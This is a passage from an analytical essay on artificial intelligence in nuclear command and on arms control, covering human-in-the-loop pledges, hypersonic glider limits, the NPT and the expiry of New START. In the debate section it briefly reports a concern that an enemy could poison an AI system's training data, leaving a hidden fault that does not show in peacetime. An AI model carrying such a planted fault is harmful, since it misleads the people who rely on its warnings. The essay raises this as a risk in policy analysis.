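In the debate that Williams moderated on 24 January 2025, CSIS assigned Mineiro, who works on space security, to argue for relying more on AI in nuclear command and Scharre to argue against it. Mineiro admitted at the start that she was probably exaggerating a little for the sake of debate. Scharre was also more one-sided than in his earlier writing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), he and Michael Depp had accepted that well-designed AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient.

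Mineiro would have allowed AI almost everywhere except in the automatic release of weapons. She thought it could speed up warning and help with war games, planning and modelling the effects of nuclear weapons. Under questioning she was more restrictive, saying she did not want generative AI to help write the response to an attack. She thought AI became less suitable as the process moved from identifying a threat to deciding what to do about it.

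Scharre called AI too unreliable for a job with no room for failure. He said that it lacked training data, and that an enemy could poison the data it did have, leaving a fault that would not show in peacetime. Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University, replied that people had a poor record too. Scharre himself had mentioned that the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007. Andrews thought an automatic reminder might have helped. Scharre accepted simple checks of that sort but objected to complex systems that their operators did not understand.

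By the end, both speakers wanted machines to handle tasks with plenty of data and people to make the judgements. Scharre opposed using AI to predict a surprise attack but called its use to identify and track mobile missile launchers sensible. That task meets his test of reliability because software can learn it from many real pictures. But the task is also close to the tracking of nuclear forces that Shanahan warns against. A tracking system that works perfectly could damage strategic stability more than one that often fails, because it would put a rival's retaliatory force at greater risk.

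In her introduction, Williams described an "emerging vision" in which AI will influence nuclear decisions whether or not the people making them realise it. Mineiro later said that a person would always be responsible for a failure, because everyone knows who can order nuclear use. Williams asked whether investigators would always be able to trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information behind the order and something went wrong, and Mineiro answered that they would not.

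This was a serious concession because, if nobody can trace an error after a crisis, the president is unlikely to spot it during one. The president would remain accountable for the decision, but the public and the armed forces might never learn what had gone wrong or how to correct it.

### What a human in the loop rules out

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise clearly forbids a computer that detects an attack and fires back by itself.

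Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, if the Soviet Union's Cold War system Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order to fire. If those accounts are correct, a government could claim that such a system had a human in the loop, because people would still have launched the missiles, even though a machine would have determined when. Historians disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

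The pledge also allows many uses of AI before the decision. Horowitz notes that a country could promise human control over launch and still use AI to recognise missiles in its early-warning system. Members of a science advisory group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, feared that a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient, because new technology can undermine the information people use to decide. The organisation's report, NTI (2025), draws on interviews with 32 experts.

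Some versions of the promise go further than others. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France pledged "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US nuclear policy review of the same year used similar words. "Informing" could extend the pledge to warnings and advice as well as the final order. But the three governments did not define which actions were critical, and an officer who approves every alarm without checking it is still "involved". As Shanahan points out, the governments' joint paper does not mention AI. The State Department also put this language into a draft of its declaration on military AI, but removed every reference to nuclear weapons from the final version, which 60 countries have endorsed.

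In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not extend this to the information behind that decision. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, observes that they addressed the question most people think of first, whether leaders would let a machine start a nuclear war. Scharre called China's agreement a huge diplomatic win, but said the next step was to work out what it meant in practice.

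### Who has promised what

In February 2024 Williams proposed, as one option for P5 talks, a joint commitment to keep a human in the loop. She wrote that four of the five had already made such a commitment, alone or together, but did not name them or cite a source. Her count looks premature, because only the United States, Britain and France are known to have made such declarations by then, all in 2022. The Business Standard's *AI and nukes*, which was online by June 2024, reported that a senior US official had recently urged both China and Russia to match them. Horowitz also lists four committed states, but his evidence for China is the statement of November 2024. Williams may have had an earlier, more general Chinese statement in mind. If not, her count became correct only with that November statement, nine months after she published it.

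Russia is the only one of the five states that has not made a human-in-the-loop statement. The day before the CSIS debate, Putin and President Trump were reported to be interested in restarting arms control talks. Williams closed the event by suggesting that such a statement could be a topic, though she acknowledged that Russia had historically been reluctant to sign one. One possible reason, based on Horowitz's theory, is that a government that fears an attack on its leaders may want to keep an automatic option. The pledge would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot see from the outside how much of a decision was made by software.

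The UN General Assembly took a broader approach on 1 December 2025, adopting a resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France despite their 2022 promise. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. No P5 country therefore supported the resolution, although four had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

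The United States and China have since returned to the subject on their own. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

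Bessent's description covers far more decisions than the Biden–Xi statement, but it sets a weaker standard, since humans need only be "involved". The crews of the Patriot batteries in 2003 would have met that standard. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

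## Arms control for hypersonic weapons and other new technologies

The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Williams explains in CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START and What It Means* that the two countries checked compliance through on-site inspections and data exchanges. These methods work for objects as large as missiles, but not for many newer technologies. In the 2024 King's College paper, Williams pointed out that verification has historically relied on counting rules, but digital capabilities are much harder to count. An inspector who finds one copy of a targeting program does not know how many others exist, and the program's owner could install a better version the next day.

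Rivals also have different forces, so a limit of 20 hypersonic missiles each would severely restrict a country that depends on them to get past its rival's defences, but would not affect one that does not want any. Governments are also reluctant to give up a technology before they know what it can do.

### What a glide vehicle can do

Williams addressed the problem of unlike forces in *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* about hypersonic glide vehicles (HGVs).

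HGVs differ from ballistic missiles more in flight path than in speed. Lee (2022), in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, notes that ballistic missiles often travel at more than 20 times the speed of sound, while a weapon needs only five times to count as hypersonic. A ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc through space, so a defender can work out where it will land and where to send an interceptor. An HGV glides through the atmosphere and can turn, so its target may remain unclear until late in the flight.

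Flying lower also shortens radar warning, because ground-based radar cannot detect objects beyond the curve of the Earth. It could detect a ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glider at 40 kilometres from only about 700. At ten times the speed of sound, the glider would cover that distance in about four minutes. Satellites could still detect the heat of the launch, so leaders might know a weapon was coming well before they knew where it was going.

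They might not know what it was carrying either. *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the United States has said it will put only non-nuclear warheads on its gliders. China and Russia have made no such statement. Even an American strike could cause alarm. Lee imagines one against a terrorist in northern Pakistan, where three nuclear powers would see the missile coming and none could be sure it was not the target.

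Russia deployed a long-range glider, Avangard, in 2019, and President Putin boasted that no missile defence could stop it. In August 2021 China sent a glider into orbit and brought it down towards a target, although the Soviet Union had worked on orbital weapons in the 1960s.

In "Remaining relevant", Williams argued that hypersonic weapons would make countries rely more on nuclear weapons, because faster delivery could put existing nuclear forces at greater risk. The argument about speed is unconvincing because long-range ballistic missiles are already faster. A better reason for concern is that hypersonic weapons can turn and approach below a radar's view. Even so, UNIDIR considers the military usefulness of hypersonic gliders uncertain.

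### Trading unlike forces

In asymmetric arms control, the parties limit different kinds or numbers of weapons. At the end of the Cold War, for example, Washington and Moscow separately announced different cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons.

Williams's 2019 article applied this idea to HGVs. According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Williams developed several plausible scenarios in which countries building HGVs could agree on limits. She thought fixed, equal limits were unlikely to address the political reasons countries want the weapons, and proposed the principles of "dynamism, equilibrium, and equanimity". The contrast with fixed limits suggests that she wanted terms that could change as forces change, and an overall balance instead of equal numbers.

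Williams thought that merely possessing gliders was unlikely to tempt a country to strike first in a crisis, as long as existing agreements did not leave one side especially vulnerable. Grauer replies that gliders might still encourage escalation once a war had begun, which her argument does not cover. He also points out that countries are likely to use new technologies together, for instance by following a cyber attack with a glider strike, while the articles in the journal issue mostly study them one at a time.

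Trading limits on gliders for limits on missile defences illustrates how an unequal bargain could work. Suppose Russia expects to have 60 ballistic warheads left after an American first strike, and the United States has 40 interceptors. Even if every interceptor hits, 20 warheads get through. If the United States builds 100 interceptors, Russia can no longer count on any getting through, so it has a strong reason to build gliders. The two countries might therefore agree to limit the United States to 40 interceptors and Russia to 20 gliders. The United States would forgo more interceptors in return for a ceiling on weapons it cannot shoot down, and Russia would accept that ceiling in return for keeping its second-strike capability.

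Each side could count the other's launchers, but American inspectors would also have to tell whether a missile carried a glider or an ordinary warhead. Russian inspectors could count interceptors but not measure improvements to the software that guides them, and 40 improved interceptors might worry Russia as much as 60 old ones.

Russia has proposed something similar. According to FlightGlobal, it offered to count hypersonic missiles under New START if the United States would accept limits on missile defences. The United States repeatedly refused and insisted that China join the talks, which China would not do. Because their forces were unequal, the two countries had something to exchange, but the United States evidently valued its freedom to build defences more than a limit on Russian gliders.

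### Which danger a treaty should address

Carrie Lee, who was teaching at the US Army War College when she wrote her article, thinks researchers should establish which effects of hypersonic weapons are most dangerous, and whether some might even be stabilising, before proposing limits on them. She cites Williams's article as an example of work that instead seems to assume any agreement would help.

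Williams argues that the effect of hypersonic weapons on stability depends mainly on their range. Short- and medium-range missiles could quickly destroy air defences, which would help Russia to seize territory in the Baltic states or China to attack Taiwan before anyone could respond. Long-range gliders such as Avangard may improve stability, because they give Russia confidence that it could retaliate despite American missile defences. An agreement that covered only long-range weapons could therefore reduce stability.

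Lee also expects limits on numbers to achieve little. An attacker needs only a few hypersonic missiles to open a path for cheaper weapons, and the price already discourages large stocks. She cites estimates of $106 million for each US Army hypersonic missile, compared with a little over $1 million for a cruise missile. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly warns that limits or a ban would constrain only expensive niche weapons that countries are unlikely to use in large numbers.

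Lee is a little unfair to Williams, who also rejected flat limits and asked how gliders would affect arms races and crises. But Lee's distinction by range is an improvement. In the exchange described above, Russia would limit the long-range gliders that Lee considers least dangerous and could keep building the short-range missiles that worry her most.

Lee's alternatives also have problems. She would severely limit or ban short-range hypersonic missiles, and suggests that countries could also reject missiles able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, but she concedes that Russia and China have little incentive to agree. She thinks cheating would be easy to detect because the weapons need special materials and test facilities. Monitoring these might reveal a secret development programme, but it would not show which type of warhead a missile already in service was carrying.

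### Limiting behaviour instead of weapons

By 2023 Williams was looking for agreements that did not depend on counting weapons. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kühn and Williams (2023) wrote that traditional arms control, in which nuclear powers formally agree to reduce their arsenals, had "broken down altogether".

The approach Kühn and Williams have since developed relies on informal promises about what armed forces do, such as where they hold exercises or which targets they leave alone. A president could make such a promise without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Cold War precedents include a 1972 agreement on safety rules for American and Soviet ships that met at sea. For the United States and China, Kühn and Williams suggest discouraging cyber attacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites. This could reduce the danger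 from entanglement.

The campaign against destructive anti-satellite tests is the best-known recent example. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites, Cosmos-1408, with a missile. Tests like this leave debris in orbit that can damage other spacecraft. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests with missiles launched from Earth. As Williams notes, the promise became the basis of a UN resolution that 154 countries supported.

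This promise can work without inspectors, because a country that breaks it scatters wreckage that others can track. But it covers very little, so it does more to protect satellites from debris than from attack. SpaceNews notes that a country may still develop anti-satellite missiles, use them in a war and practise by aiming to miss. China has relied on non-destructive tests since 2007, and Russia carried out many before it hit Cosmos-1408. A US official, Eric Desautels, acknowledged that the promise does not cover anti-satellite weapons based in space.

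Other promises would be much harder to check. A country might not discover that a rival had broken into its early-warning network, and a government could leave the network alone for years and then attack it in the first hour of a war. A written rule against attacking these networks might still persuade military planners to take them off their target lists, but rivals could not rely on it in a crisis. The proposed P5 pledge to keep a human in the loop would be similarly hard to check.

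Governments would also have to agree on what counts as responsible behaviour. Kühn and Williams recognise that the United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives, so other countries may see the rules as serving American interests. China says that preventing crises should come before managing them, and its complaints include American naval patrols near its coast. But China already tells Russia in advance about ballistic missile launches, so Kühn and Williams think it might accept a similar arrangement with the United States.

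### Technology and the NPT

Williams has also urged members of the NPT to discuss technology. In "Remaining relevant", she gave several reasons why they had rarely done so. They were busy with other matters, including Iran, North Korea and a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Some were reluctant to discuss anything non-nuclear, and in 2017 and 2018 members argued over whether the NPT was the right place to talk about chemical weapons in Syria. The treaty's procedures are also slow.

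In the 2024 paper, Williams described four ways in which technology strains the treaty. A country that falls behind in conventional technology may rely more on its nuclear weapons. Technologies that threaten nuclear forces may set off a race to improve those forces. 3D printing and similar methods could provide new ways to build a nuclear weapon. Most emerging technologies are not yet subject to arms control.

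Williams's example of the first strain is Russia, which relies on nuclear weapons because it sees itself as weaker than NATO in conventional forces. But much of its present weakness comes from losses in Ukraine, which it suffered despite investing in drones and hypersonic missiles, so a gap in technology is only part of the explanation. The fourth item is more a reason why governments have done so little about the other three than a separate danger.

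Williams counted 27 uses of the word "technology" in the draft final document of the NPT's 2022 review conference, but only one concerned the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. This is a rough measure of how little attention the subject received, since the treaty also promotes peaceful nuclear technology and its documents would be expected to mention it often. The one relevant passage would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to understand and reduce the vulnerabilities that new technologies create, but it did not explain how, and Russia blocked the document.

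In 2020 Williams proposed a commission of officials and outside experts to study the risks. By 2024 she wanted a science and technology working group within the NPT, with one chair from a country with nuclear weapons and one from a country without them. She suggested Britain and Mexico, or the United States and South Africa. The group would study the risks, look for ways to reduce them and identify helpful uses of technology. In 2020, for example, researchers demonstrated a Finnish prototype that used blockchain, a digital record that is hard to alter secretly, to help track nuclear material.

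Williams concedes that members already have a full agenda and that a new subject could distract them from disarmament. They work by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. They are also deeply divided between countries that rely on nuclear weapons and those that want faster disarmament. She accepts that a debate about technology could deepen this division, but hopes that giving countries without nuclear weapons a larger role would ease it.

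Her working group could start with a few willing members, as Britain and Norway did when they worked together on how to verify disarmament, but it would still need everyone's consent to put its recommendations into a final document. The 2026 review conference, like the one in 2022, ended without agreement. This supports her worry about consensus, but it isn't evidence that more attention to technology would have changed the result.

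### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year without resuming inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Trump declined and called for talks that would also include China.

Shortly before the treaty expired, Williams wrote for CSIS that its end would not automatically start an arms race or end arms control. She argued that the United States should "diversify and expand" its nuclear arsenal, without a massive build-up, while seeking new agreements. Her options included loading more warheads onto existing missiles, which could roughly double the number deployed, and buying weapons for regional wars. Another option was to leave nuclear plans unchanged and invest in conventional forces, but she thought this could make allies doubt American protection and consider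 building their own bombs.

Williams based much of this argument on how the three arsenals had changed since 2010. Russia's nuclear-capable systems had grown by an average of 22 per cent and China's force of intercontinental missiles by 88 per cent, while the American intercontinental force had shrunk by 11 per cent. She concluded that if this was an arms race, the United States was losing it.

These figures show the direction of change but not the size of each force. A country that goes from 50 missiles to 94 has increased its force by 88 per cent, but still has far fewer missiles than one that has cut its force from 450 to 400. The treaty limited American long-range forces and never applied to China, so a falling American total is partly a sign that the treaty worked.

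Williams quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that if the United States added warheads, Russia would do the same and China would use this as an excuse for its own build-up. She replies that Russia and China have been expanding their arsenals despite American restraint. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks restraint is enough, but it does not show that they would ignore an American expansion. Williams had warned in "Remaining relevant" that without arms control or regular talks, governments are more likely to assume the worst about each other. Once inspections have ended, Moscow might see an expansion that Washington considers modest as much larger.

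To reach new agreements, Williams proposed that Trump meet Putin and Xi and that all three commit to hotlines, human control over nuclear decisions and the NPT. She also wanted other countries to hold Russia and China to account, and criticised South Africa for abstaining on four UN resolutions about Ukraine. Two years earlier she had suggested South Africa as a possible co-chair of her working group, so the political divisions she worried about in 2024 now affect one of her own proposals.

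None of the commitments she suggested for the three leaders would limit a particular weapon. They are closer to her work with Kühn on behaviour than to her 2019 proposals for limiting gliders. They would be easier to agree on, but they would not give Washington the information about Russian forces that it got from inspections.

CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* describes the administration's policy as a more flexible nuclear deterrent combined with broader arms control, and includes "denuclearization" among the president's ambitions. That word usually means giving up nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a more flexible deterrent. The aims fit together better if it means limits on all three countries' arsenals, including the Russian short-range weapons that New START left out.

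In *Who Wants Stability?*, Ariga doubts that the three governments even agree on what stability means. Williams thought a meeting of leaders might tempt Xi, although China has usually avoided anything resembling arms control. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control over nuclear use somewhat supports her view that Xi may make commitments at that level. But Russia did not take part, and the statement set no limit on anyone's nuclear weapons.
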